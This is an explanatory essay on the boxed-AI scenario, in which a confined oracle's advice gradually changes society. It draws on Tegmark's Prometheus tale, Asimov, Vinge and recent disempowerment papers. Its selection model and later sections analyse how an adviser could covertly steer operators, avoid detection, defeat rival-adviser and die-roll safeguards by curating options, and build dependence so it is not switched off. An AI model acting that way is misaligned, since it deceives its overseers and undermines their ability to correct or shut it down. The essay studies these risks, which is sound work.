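# The boxed-AI scenario: a confined system whose advice gradually changes society

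## What is the boxed-AI scenario, and where does it come from?

The boxed-AI scenario is a thought experiment about a highly capable AI system that runs on isolated computers and can act on the world only by giving advice. The people in charge of it follow some of its advice and come back with more questions. Over the years, the advice they follow changes the economy, the media and politics until society as a whole is different. The question is how much protection confinement gives against this kind of change, assuming the system never escapes.

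Confinement, or boxing, means running an AI on isolated hardware so that it affects the world only through a narrow, supervised output, such as text on a single screen. The operators are the people who put questions to the confined system and decide whether to act on its answers. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. The Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom later wrote a paper about this design. An AI is misaligned if it has aims its developers did not intend. A confined system need not be misaligned, and some of the more awkward versions of the scenario don't assume that it is.

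### The tale of the Omega Team

The fullest version of the scenario is the fictional prelude to *Life 3.0* (2017), a book by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. It follows the Omega Team, a secret group inside a technology company, and Prometheus, the AI the team builds. The science magazine Nautilus also published the prelude as an excerpt titled *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omegas believe that someone less idealistic will build such a system if they don't. They concentrate on making Prometheus good at one task, programming AI systems, so that it can redesign itself. They start it at nine on a Friday morning, and by two in the afternoon its fifth version has far exceeded their benchmarks. That night they put it to work earning money.

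Prometheus runs on long rows of racks in an access-controlled room with no Internet connection. Its knowledge of the world comes from a local copy of much of the web. It can only output messages and documents, which go to a computer that the Omegas control. They confine it because they are unsure how its goals will evolve as it rewrites itself.

They choose what to sell with that worry in mind. Their first income comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. Prometheus can handle about half of the task categories, and it writes a separate program for each that does only that task. The Omegas run these programs on rented cloud servers, each inside a stripped-down virtual machine (a program that simulates a computer) nicknamed Pandora's Box. For transcription work, one audio file goes in and one text document comes out, and the box then wipes its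 memory and reinstalls the program. Every dollar spent on computing brings in more than two dollars. The Omegas stop at about a million dollars a day because earning more would draw attention.

The Omegas settle on animated films, because what they release has to be valuable, purely digital and easy for a person to understand. Computer games would have earned far more (the team expected perhaps $250 million in a week from one title, and before long $10 billion from a whole range), but a security specialist talks them out of it. A game needs full access to the player's hardware, so it cannot run inside Pandora's Box, and nobody on the team can fully understand what a complicated program written by Prometheus would do on a connected machine. The same objection rules out most other software. The team also decides against the stock market, because new rules on derivatives had limited their options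 and their own products promised higher returns. Later the Omegas refuse to build robotic factories that Prometheus could control directly, and they buy advertisements and hire staff themselves.

The Omegas sort products by whether a product could carry Prometheus's code onto the Internet, which a game could do but a cartoon could not. Films are about the safest product by this measure, but the team goes on to use films, news and lessons to change what people believe.

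A streaming site with new animated series earns $10 million a day within a month, overtakes Netflix after two months and passes $100 million a day after three. The cover story is that independent producers in distant towns make the series. The Omegas also rely increasingly on Prometheus for advice in the ordinary sense. In its first week it gives them a step-by-step growth plan, which it keeps revising, and they come to regard Prometheus as "the perfect oracle". They hire scientists and engineers at several sites and give them research reports written by Prometheus, pretending that the reports come from colleagues at the other sites. Firms that nobody connects with the team sell the resulting new batteries, solar panels, drugs and robots. Over the years the robots replace most workers in sectors from manufacturing to fishing. The firms spend a good part of their profits on community projects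 that hire many of the people laid off, and Prometheus works out which jobs will please a given town most for the least cost.

Within a year of the launch, the Omegas add free news channels that carry no advertising and are designed to lose money. In a politically divided country, they run a separate channel for each faction, with apparently different owners. Where a government interferes, the channels comply, following a private motto about telling the truth but "maybe not the whole truth". Prometheus advises on which politicians to show in a good light, which ones the channels can expose and whom to bribe. At first the aim is only to gain trust, and the channels become the most trusted news sources in the world. About two years after Prometheus's launch, they start persuading viewers in earnest, beginning with causes that few viewers would object to, such as calming old conflicts and reducing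 the risk of nuclear war. Free online courses also persuade, through sequences of videos that each shift the viewer's opinion a little and make the viewer want to watch the next.

The team's political programme has seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts in government social services, cuts in military spending, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. Tegmark says their purpose is to wear down every existing centre of power. Five weaken the state directly. The other two are democracy, which gives the team's business empire more influence over who governs, and socially responsible companies, which take over services that governments used to provide. Voters support the programme because their lives are improving. Before Prometheus, the poorest half of humanity earned about 4 percent of the world's income, so the companies can win these people over by sharing a modest fraction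 of their profits. Parties that adopt the slogans win landslides with candidates whom Prometheus selected. The companies then form a Humanitarian Alliance, whose budget eventually far exceeds that of all governments combined, and it gradually takes on the role of a world government. Coups and uprisings remove the few rulers who resist.

The tale is looser than the strict scenario, in which documents come out of a room and a group of people act on them. Programs written by Prometheus run outside the room, though only in virtual boxes. Prometheus also finds news stories by monitoring the Internet in real time, which a disconnected machine could hardly do unless data came in through a one-way feed. And the Omegas do much more than take advice. They lie about who they are and bribe people.

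The story is limited as evidence because Tegmark gives Prometheus whatever ability the next step requires, including accurate predictions of how long engineers will take to understand a new idea. The book's reviewer in New Left Review complained that he passes over the practical difficulties of building such a system, and doubted that a disembodied machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter. That doubt applies especially to a confined AI, which may have only a copy of the web to learn from. Systems trained mostly on text have since become more capable than the reviewer's remark would suggest, but planning a world economy from a sealed room is much harder than anything they have done.

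### Three variants

The same outward events could have quite different causes, depending on who, if anyone, wants the change.

In the directed variant, the operators want to change society and the AI helps them. In Tegmark's prelude, for example, the Omegas plan to take over the world before they switch Prometheus on, and it then helps them do so. The story doesn't require a misaligned AI. The problem is the old political one that a small group has too much power, and confining the AI doesn't address this because the same group controls the confinement.

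In the covert variant, the AI has its own aims and chooses its advice to further them without the operators noticing. The prelude would fit this version with only one change, if the growth plan from the first week served Prometheus's own aims as well as the team's. The Omegas would have read much the same plan and, for a long time, earned the same money. They seem not to realise how odd it is to lock Prometheus up because they do not know what its goals will become, and then adopt its plan for the world economy.

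In the unintended variant, nobody is trying to change society. The operators ask for one thing at a time, the AI answers as well as it can, and the side effects accumulate. Tegmark's prelude includes two such effects, neither of which he presents as something the team set out to achieve. Stock markets keep falling, partly because the new companies do not sell shares to the public, and the fall threatens ordinary people who had counted on their pension funds. The movement for a universal basic income collapses because the community projects have taken its place. In a pure case of the unintended variant, the whole transformation would consist of effects like these.

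Mixtures are possible and perhaps more likely than any pure case. Operators with their own grand plan would find it hard to notice a second plan inside it, because they expect the world to change and are pleased when it does.

Tegmark (2017) returns to Prometheus in chapter 4, under the headings "Totalitarianism" and "Prometheus Takes Over the World". SuperSummary's study guide describes two darker endings. In one, the team uses Prometheus to set up a police state, which is still the directed variant but with worse operators. In the other, Prometheus breaks free and takes control itself. To explain why it would want to, Tegmark asks the reader to imagine that a disease has killed everyone over five except you, and that a group of kindergartners has locked you in a cell and asked you to help humanity flourish. You would probably find it painfully slow to explain everything to them from the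 cell. The prisoner bears the children no ill will and may share their goal, so impatience alone can be a reason to want to get out.

According to New Left Review's account, Tegmark insists that Prometheus would escape sooner or later. So in chapter 4, the AI has aims of its own and escapes to pursue them. The covert variant, in which the AI stays in its box and controls people through what it tells them, falls between the prelude and that ending.

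### Earlier forms of the idea

People were already imagining a machine that steers a society when hardly any computers existed. On 28 December 1948, the French newspaper *Le Monde* printed an article by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and philosopher trained in mathematical logic (Futuribles, *DUBARLE Dominique*). He was reviewing *Cybernetics*, published two months earlier, in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded a general science of control and communication. In *La machine à gouverner*, a history of the article and its reception, Triclot (2010) notes that almost no machine in the world then deserved to be called a computer, and certainly none in France.

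Dubarle imagined a device that collects information on production and the market, takes account of average human psychology and works out how a situation will most probably develop. If it were extended to all political decisions, it would become a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine. He described its power using John von Neumann's game theory, the mathematics of how players choose their best strategies given what the others may do. The machine would make the state the best-informed player in every game. Everyone else would then have to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, and the state could bring this about without violence.

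In Wiener's English translation, the machine works from "quantities which it is possible to measure". The French original, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), instead refers to "mesures" that it is possible to "prendre", which more naturally means steps that one could take. The machine forecasts from data on the English reading, whereas on the French reading it works out what would follow from the available policies, which is close to recommending one of them. Triclot's paraphrase, in which the model includes the effects of our policies, supports the French reading.

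Dubarle did not expect such a machine soon. Human affairs, he argued, resemble games whose rules keep changing, partly because the players react to each result. His example was the failure of the Gallup poll in the American presidential election a few weeks earlier. As far as he could judge, predictions could be stable only if the mass of players knew too little to react, which a skilled player could arrange, or were willing to leave their decisions to a privileged few. The world of the Omega Team meets both conditions fairly well, because the voters have never heard of Prometheus and many of them feel more loyal to the Alliance than to their own government. Dubarle soon moderated his view. Triclot quotes a 1950 essay in which Dubarle wrote that the means for a scientifically effective government had barely begun to exist.

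Wiener answered him in the revised edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book first published in 1950. He quotes the article at length, then argues that the machine is "far too crude and imperfect" to gain control over humanity by itself. He worries instead that a person or a group might use such machines, though helpless on their own, to increase their control over everyone else. This is the directed variant, and Tegmark's prelude reads like an illustration of it.

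Wiener also describes the other two variants, in less developed form. He recalls Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which machines that cannot act conquer mankind by using people as their organs. He treats this as a figure of speech, which was reasonable given the machines of his day. He also retells W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for a sum of money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at the factory. The paw grants the wish exactly as stated, and the harm comes from what the wish left out. Wiener thinks a decision-making machine that cannot learn will be just as literal-minded. One that can learn resembles the djinnee in the bottle, because nothing obliges it to decide as its owners would have.

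In an October 1980 article in *Le Monde*, which Pièces et main d'œuvre reprint alongside Dubarle's, Lucien Kalfon worried mainly about the people who use the machines. He warned that the myth of intelligent machines threatens freedom, because people who hide behind a machine give up responsibility for their choices. He thought the machines themselves were incapable of scheming. Governing machines, he wrote, are not in themselves machines for influencing anybody. They answer questions, and people always think up and ask those questions. The boxed-AI scenario is largely an attempt to test whether his claim about the machines still holds when the machine understands the consequences of its answers better than the questioner does.

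In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), limiting computers to advice fails to keep humans in control. Four great computers, the Machines, plan the world's economy, and human executives carry out their recommendations. Small problems appear, such as an overproduction of steel and a canal that falls behind schedule. The official in charge of the world suspects that opponents of the Machines are ignoring their instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin argues instead that the Machines have allowed for this disobedience and shaped their answers so that these opponents lose their positions, with very little harm to anyone else. This is the covert variant of the scenario, in which the Machines remain boxed, and their aims are benevolent. It is unclear whether they count as misaligned, because their builders gave them a law against harming a human being, but they act on a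 broader law about humanity that nobody gave them.

The modern argument about confinement starts from a 1965 sentence by the British mathematician I. J. Good, which both Tegmark and Vinge quote. Good wrote that the first machine to surpass human intellect would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His machine is already an adviser, and people most need its advice on how to control it.

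K. Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that people could confine superhuman systems, examine their results and use those results safely. He expected such systems in the near future and thought they threatened the human status quo. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge replied in March 1993, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house with limited data access to their masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally bring freedom. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly shorter version apparently meant for the magazine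 *Whole Earth Review*, replaces the "helpful advice" with "a way to escape".

At Vinge's figure of a million times human speed, one week outside gives the system a million weeks, or about 19,000 years, to think. While an operator spends an hour reading a memo, the system has 114 years to think about what to say next. It could do ten years of planning in a little over five minutes.

The figure measures only speed, though. Vinge called this kind of system only weakly superhuman, and asked whether a dog's mind would arrive at any human insight if it ran for a thousand years. Thinking faster also doesn't supply facts. An economy takes months or years to respond to a new policy, so a confined system would have vast amounts of time to compose an answer but very little feedback on whether the last one worked. The 19,000 years are a good reason to suppose that such a system could choose every word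 of a recommendation with care, but a much weaker reason to suppose that it could foresee how the recommendation will affect a country ten years later.

Vinge's prisoner also wants to get out, and it gives advice to that end. The boxed-AI scenario keeps his picture of slow masters and a fast adviser but drops the escape. This also separates it from the best-known test of confinement, the AI-box conversations of 2002. In these, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI over text chat and in the first two rounds talked the volunteer guarding him into letting him out. The conversations tested whether a person could be talked into opening the box, while the scenario concerns how an AI's advice could change society even if it stays confined.

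### What the scenario assumes

In its strict form the scenario rests on four assumptions:

1. High capability. The system understands people and economies well enough that its advice usually works better than what the operators would have thought of themselves. Otherwise they would soon stop asking.

2. A box that holds. Throughout the whole period, nothing reaches the world except the supervised output.

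3. Operators who act on advice. They are free to reject any recommendation, meaning any answer that proposes a course of action, but they follow enough of them to make a difference.

4. Many rounds. The operators come back with new questions year after year, from a world that the earlier answers have already altered, so no single answer has to achieve very much.

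## How could advice alone change a society if the box never opens?

If operators keep returning to the confined system for advice, each round can change society a little without anyone breaking a rule.

### From one question to the next

In an invented case, a government worries that local newspapers are dying, and the operators ask the system how to save them. The system recommends vouchers that households can spend on any newspaper subscription. It could instead have recommended a tax credit for publishers, cheaper postage, a levy on online platforms or grants for young reporters, and as far as the operators can tell, any of these would save about as many papers for about as much money. The operators choose the vouchers, and a ministry writes the rules and hires staff to run the scheme. Readers spend most of their vouchers on papers with well-known names, and small publishers sell out to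 the chains that own those papers. Five years later, the press has fewer owners and the chains lobby to keep the vouchers. The government now worries about this concentration, and the operators ask the system what to do about it.

The system contributed one memo, and officials, publishers and readers did everything else. The operators had asked only about newspapers saved and money spent, so they compared the options on those measures and never discussed ownership. The ministry turned the memo into rules and jobs that will outlast the memo, and its staff can do their work without knowing where the idea came from. When the operators ask their next question, the system will be advising on a problem it helped to create, using statistics from a country partly shaped by its earlier advice.

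Advice could enter a single decision at several points. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence without an AI takeover, describes a scenario in which politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. The paper also notes that the economy, culture and the state can influence one another in harmful ways as easily as in useful ones. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. A change in newspaper ownership could likewise affect elections and, through them, later press laws.

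Restricting a system to very short answers doesn't stop its advice from changing society. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), Armstrong considers an oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". He writes that such an oracle would need much longer to talk anyone into anything, but its answers could still push human development in certain directions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had observed in their 2012 paper on oracles that a system could do this just by answering "undetermined" to selected questions.

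Suppose a research funder submits a hundred open questions and funds work only on those the oracle answers definitely. If the oracle marks ten of them "undetermined", it has about 17 trillion ways to choose which ten, and each choice distributes the money slightly differently. A false "undetermined" is also harder to expose than a false "yes", since nobody can refute it without settling the question themselves. Even without bad intent, an oracle whose knowledge is weaker in some fields than others would draw funding away from those fields in the same way.

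### A selection model

A small calculation shows how large the combined effect of such choices can be. Suppose the system faces 100 decisions like the one about newspapers, each with five options that look equally good to the operators. Each option also has a hidden effect that the operators neither measure nor ask about. The hidden effects are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A positive number might stand for more concentrated ownership of the press and a negative number for less.

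An adviser that ignores the hidden effect when picking among the five options gets 0 on average. After 100 decisions, its total has a standard deviation of √100, or 10, so it usually ends up between −20 and 20. A steering adviser chooses answers for where they lead the world as well as for how well they answer the question. If it always picks the option with the largest hidden effect, it gets about 1.16 per decision on average, the expected maximum of five standard normal draws. After 100 decisions, its total is about 116, give or take 7.

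Suppose one unit is a tenth of a percentage point in the share of readers whose newspaper belongs to the largest chain. Unbiased advice would then leave that share within about two points of where it would have been anyway, while steering would raise it by almost twelve. The effect of steering grows in proportion to the number of decisions, but the random drift from unbiased advice grows only with the square root of that number. Yet each recommendation would be as good as the alternatives on everything the operators could see.

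The figure of 116 depends on some generous assumptions. The adviser knows every hidden effect exactly, the operators always follow it, and the effects add up without wearing off. Relaxing them one at a time gives the following:

| Variation | Average per decision | Total after 100 decisions | Standard deviation of unbiased total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five options, independent effects | 1.16 | 116 | 10 |
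| Two options, independent effects | 0.56 | 56 | 10 |
| Five options whose effects correlate at 0.5 | 0.82 | 82 | 10 |
| Five options whose effects correlate at 0.9 | 0.37 | 37 | 10 |
| Five options, adviser's estimates correlate at 0.1 with the true effects | 0.12 | 12 | 10 |
| Five options, 5 percent of the total wears off between decisions | 1.16 | 23 | 3.2 |

Options for the same problem often have similar side effects, which reduces the gain from choosing among them. If any two options correlate at ρ, the average gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so it falls to zero when ρ is 1. Hidden effects may also correlate across decisions, for instance because an economic trend pushes them all the same way. If every hidden effect in the series correlates with every other at 0.1, steering still yields about 110, but the unbiased total now has a standard deviation of 33. This would make it much harder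 for someone measuring the hidden quantity to tell steering from luck.

Exact ties are rare, but the model only needs options that the operators cannot tell apart. If they can estimate the cost of a press scheme only to within a tenth, they cannot rank schemes whose costs are within a tenth of each other.

In the unintended variant, the adviser can change society without wanting anything. Suppose it tends to recommend whichever option is easiest to explain in a memo, and ease of explanation happens to correlate at 0.3 with concentrated ownership. Its advice would then move society toward concentrated ownership by about 0.35 per decision, or 35 after 100 decisions, which is 3.5 standard deviations from the average expected by chance.

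However, the calculation doesn't specify how large each unit is. If the options that look alike to competent operators differ only trivially in their side effects, 116 units may still not add up to much. Those differences are probably larger in decisions about a press law or a pension system than in decisions about the design of a pump.

### Why nobody notices, and why it is hard to undo

A single steered decision looks ordinary, even to an official who measures ownership after each reform, because an unbiased pick would have a hidden effect of 1.16 or more about one time in eight. The official would also compare this year with last year, which already includes the effects of earlier steps. Somebody who compared the country with itself twenty years earlier would see a large change in ownership, but prices, technology and the age of the population would also have changed a lot, and any of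 these might have caused it.

Adam Oberman, a mathematician at McGill University, has built a formal model in which the standard of judgement shifts in a similar way. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes one person and one adviser that can only send messages. At any time, a fraction ε of the person's behaviour follows the advice, and the rest is what the person would have done anyway. After each message the fraction becomes

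(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.01 and nothing fades, 100 messages take reliance from zero to 63 percent. If it also fades by 0.01 a round, it levels off at 50 percent.

Suppose a safety rule allows a message only if it shifts behaviour by no more than the current level of reliance, which is the share of behaviour that follows advice. Every message passes, because advice can never shift more than that share. The rule keeps passing messages as reliance rises, so a certificate from the first day puts no useful limit on what the person eventually loses. Oberman's everyday example is a driver who asks for directions and stops checking them because they are usually right. A year later, the driver has the same goals but could not find the route alone.

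Oberman separates the harm already done to the person's situation from the further harm that reliance makes possible. A cap on reliance limits the further harm. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough can remove its incentive to build up reliance. In one worked example, an oracle rewarded for users' approval gains from building up reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not fifteen. Neither measure reverses the effects of earlier advice, so in the newspaper case the chains would remain even if the government stopped consulting the system.

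Oberman calls his equation for reliance a deliberate caricature. It assumes that a person either obeys the advice or ignores it. This omits an important possibility, that the person reads the advice and forms a better plan of their own, as good officials do all the time. The model also assumes that the person's unaided abilities stay the same. Oberman notes that they would decline with disuse, and that neither a cap nor a memory wipe would prevent this.

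Institutions lose abilities too. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for what happens when people expect machines to take over a task. Firms and individuals stop investing in the skills to do it, which makes machines more likely to take it over. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), every cycle that bypasses human judgement leaves an institution less able to exercise it. Eventually people still have the vote and formal authority but can no longer contest a decision. A ministry that had followed the confined system's advice on press policy for fifteen years would probably not have replaced the media economists who retired. Its files would consist largely of the system's memos, and a new minister who wanted a second opinion would have to ask people trained on those memos.

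Switching an oracle off becomes more harmful as society comes to depend on its advice. An oracle could, as Armstrong puts it, become so important to the economy or to society "that we dare not turn it off, whatever it does". In the first year, operators who switch the system off lose only the advantage of its advice over that of a competent staff. By the twentieth year, that staff no longer exists, and contracts, budgets and careers depend on further advice. The system is still confined and the operators can still switch it off, but doing so would harm many people who have done nothing wrong. That harm would be immediate, whereas the danger the operators want to avert may be years away or imaginary.

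Depending on a system does not by itself make a society powerless over it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of different routes to catastrophe, points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and the people in charge. A city depends completely on its waterworks and can still replace the board that runs it. The comparison holds as long as other people know how to run a waterworks. If a confined AI outperformed every human expert, someone would have to keep paying people who could take over its work, through many years in which nobody seemed to need them.

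### Can anyone foresee a society that far ahead?

Many people will object that no intelligence, however great, can plan a society's future decades ahead. Dubarle made a similar point in 1948, when he compared human affairs to games whose rules keep changing. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) gives a sociologist's reasons for it. People respond to a new technology according to how they interpret it, they organise for and against it, and events can branch, reverse or jump. He directs this argument at gradual scenarios of AI risk, but it applies equally to an adviser with a twenty-year plan. If nobody can tell how voucher-funded newspapers will affect the next election, it seems absurd that an adviser could choose vouchers for their effect on the constitution in 2060.

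However, an adviser that people consult repeatedly doesn't need a twenty-year plan, because it can observe the current situation and correct course each time. Suppose that events push some quantity up or down at random by about one unit between decisions. A plan fixed at the start will typically miss its target by 10 units after 100 decisions. An adviser that looks only one step ahead, and closes a fifth of the remaining gap with each recommendation, will typically be off by about 1.7 units, no matter how long the process runs.

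Oberman's reliance model contains a policy of this kind. If reliance never fades, an adviser that gains from it does best to build it to a certain level and give good answers from then on. Its choice in each round depends only on the current level of reliance. An adviser can pursue an aim with a clear direction, such as "more reliance than last year", through any number of surprises. A specific outcome, such as a particular constitution with a particular party in power, is far harder to reach by small corrections.

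This reply has serious weaknesses. A confined system gets slow feedback, and if it learns of the gap in the example above eight decisions late, the same rule overshoots by more each time. The adviser could correct more gently, but it would then stay further from its target. It may also misjudge its own influence. If its estimates of the hidden effects correlate at only 0.1 with the truth, it needs about 300 decisions before the steered total reaches twice the standard deviation of chance. That takes six years at one decision a week, or thirty years at ten a year. Poor foresight therefore slows steering greatly, but doesn't prevent it if the operators are patient enough.

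Using rival advisers can reduce the effect of steering more. If the operators divide their questions equally between a steering adviser and an unbiased one, the expected total after 100 decisions falls from 116 to 58. If the second adviser instead steers equally hard in the opposite direction, the expected total falls to zero. Armstrong suggests putting the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate, because a lie would then work only if they all happened to tell the same one. This works well against lies but less well against steering. Honest advisers will often disagree when five options really are equally good, so disagreement isn't evidence of steering. Very similar systems may also share a leaning, and would then agree even while steering.

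The operators may also ignore the advice. If they follow one recommendation in ten and otherwise choose at random, the total falls to about 12. Asimov's Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" allow for disobedience, which requires a very good model of the people who disobey. The operators could also ask for all five options and choose among them by rolling a die, which reduces the expected total to zero.

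Choosing by die roll does not remove the hidden effect if the adviser also draws up the list. If 25 options are equally good and the adviser shows the operators only the five with the largest hidden effects, a roll of the die among those five gives a hidden effect of about 1.34 on average. That is more than the original 1.16, even though the operators would feel that they had kept the decision for themselves.

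The forecasting objection succeeds against a master plan like the one in Tegmark's prelude, which works only if the whole world behaves as predicted. It is much weaker against a slow drift in one or two broad quantities, such as how concentrated an industry is or how much a government relies on one source of advice.

### Is it a loss of control if everyone agreed?

Suppose the system's advice does gradually change society, over a hundred steps. The operators agreed to each step, voters re-elected the government that took them, and most people like the country they now live in. It isn't obvious that anyone has lost control, or anything else.

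The steering adviser in the selection model does not clearly manipulate the operators on either of two common views of manipulation. On one view, a manipulator bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance by frightening or flattering them. On the other, the manipulator makes the person's beliefs or feelings go wrong, as a con artist does with a sad story. The adviser states nothing false, and the operators reason perfectly well on the criteria they chose. It is more like a broker who, among funds that suit a client equally well, always picks the one that pays him a commission. The client loses nothing by her own measure, but she would still be angry to find out, because he had a reason for his advice that she would have wanted to know.

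If the wrong lies in the system's hidden reason for its advice, there is no such wrong in the variant where the system doesn't intend the change, because it has no reason to hide. Yet the resulting society could be exactly the same. Manipulation can therefore explain why people would resent a covert adviser, but it cannot fully explain what they lose.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, looks at the effect on the user rather than the adviser's intent. On this account, deferring to an AI is not a problem in itself. It disempowers people if it distorts their view of reality, leads them to value judgements that are not authentically theirs, or distorts how they act. The operators are a borderline case by this standard. They correctly believe that they chose the vouchers on the merits, but they have a seriously incomplete picture of what their choices have done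 to the press.

Loss is harder to judge if people's preferences change along the way. After twenty years of large national newspapers, readers may find the old local ones parochial and not want them back. They have lost something by their original preferences but gained by their current ones. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it, and that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. Judging by the original preferences would condemn much moral progress, but judging by the final ones would approve of any indoctrination that worked. Oberman measures loss by the person's original preferences and leaves changes in those preferences to future work, which simplifies the mathematics but doesn't resolve which preferences should count.

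One way around this difficulty is to ask what people can still do and set aside, for now, whether they are content. Oberman defines a person's power as what they can guarantee regardless of what the adviser says. He takes this from the republican idea of freedom as non-domination, which the philosopher Philip Pettit developed. On this view, a servant with a kind master is unfree because the master could always decide to be less kind. Oberman also counts the adviser's actual help, so a person can be better off overall even if they can guarantee less. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment, requiring that people have lost both meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it.

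*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) includes the philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between domination, in which AI systems exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which they undermine people's ability to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, in which they play the key role in deciding humanity's future, even if nobody is worse off. A society that is steered by an AI's advice and likes the result is disenfranchised in Bales's sense. The paper itself focuses on whether people keep control of the things they care about, which they might do without controlling the AI directly.

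The operators' agreement at every step therefore tells us little about whether they are still in control. It shows that they controlled each decision, but nobody asked them about the combined effect, and they may not have known there was one. If they could see that effect and reverse it with sacrifices they were willing to make, it seems fair to say that they are still in control, however much has changed. If they couldn't, their earlier consent doesn't restore the control they have lost.

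### Gradual disempowerment

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, nobody plans the outcome, and nobody has to deceive anyone. A version of their paper appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They begin by observing that economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well today. This is partly because people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more, though it is less visible, that none of these systems can run without people.

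In the United States, wages have made up about 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending about 70 percent. The economy produces what people want because their work gives them money to spend. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. Even harmful ideologies have been limited by their need for followers, since a movement that ruins its followers eventually has too few to continue.

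If AI does the work, these protections weaken together. Firms and governments that insist on human involvement fall behind those that don't, and as each system drifts, the others become harder to correct. For instance, if a state taxes AI profits to support people who have lost their jobs, its citizens come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but decide very little. In the worse one, they can no longer compete with more productive rivals for land, energy or food.

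A strictly confined adviser doesn't fit this account very well. It does no farming, policing or tax collection, so people still do this work and can refuse to. The protection that Kulveit and colleagues consider most important would survive, at least until people followed advice to automate the work, as happens in Tegmark's tale.

The most detailed criticism is in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The critic thinks that the convincing versions of the story either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. If wages disappear, income goes to the human owners of capital. If AI systems earn money, governments can tax it. Human buyers would still decide which films and ideas succeed. The leaders of a few powerful states and companies would be few enough to reach a deal, and their truthful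 assistants would warn them if they were about to lose control. The critic guesses that everyone being disempowered even though alignment is solved is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

The critic also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. Humans are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned system might do better by human standards. The process is also slow, so people could study it and respond as it unfolds, with help from powerful AI. The point about truthful assistants is strong and also applies to the boxed scenario, since operators could ask an honest adviser what its last hundred recommendations have added up to. The argument that people could respond later is less convincing, because it assumes that they will still have the skills and independent sources they need by the time they notice.

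One of the paper's authors addresses part of this question in the discussion under *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*. He writes that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve collective action problems, where each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. He imagines small states in an arms race that send AI diplomats to negotiate. The diplomats might stop the race, or they might compete to commit to threats first, which would rule out a settlement. He isn't certain which would happen, and thinks it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes more intelligent at the same time.

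Jedlička finds it implausible that every feedback would make matters worse and society would slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, as happens in the gradual scenarios. People who feel threatened by a technology usually organise against it, so he expects serious conflict long before the end of any such process. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run security forces to predict and prevent unrest, which partly answers his objection. But the boxed scenario has no such forces, so opponents could march, strike and vote as they always have. They would first need a grievance, though. In the newspaper case the small publishers have the clearest one, but most of them sold their papers at a price they accepted.

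## Why would a system that only answers questions steer anyone?

The selection model includes no reason why the steering adviser always picks the option with the largest hidden effect. An actual system might choose that way because it has aims of its own, or because its developers reward it for accurate predictions that people act on or for answers that people like. Pursuing its own aims would require planning over many questions, while learning to please people requires only that they grade its answers and sometimes grade a pleasant answer higher than a true one.

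### Aims of its own

If a confined system has an aim that reaches beyond the question in front of it, such as curing malaria, proving theorems or filling the world with paperclips, it will achieve more by staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls these instrumental goals because they help achieve almost any other goal, and nobody has to build them in. He adds that words such as "seek" are shorthand, as when people say that a plant seeks sunlight, and imply nothing about consciousness.

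These goals take a modest form for a confined adviser, which stays in operation if the operators keep asking questions and gains influence if they act on more of its answers. If two press schemes would save equally many newspapers, a system with almost any long-term aim would therefore favour the one that leaves the ministry more dependent on its advice. A system that aims to cure malaria and one that aims to make paperclips would both recommend that scheme, so the operators could not tell from the recommendation which aim the system has.

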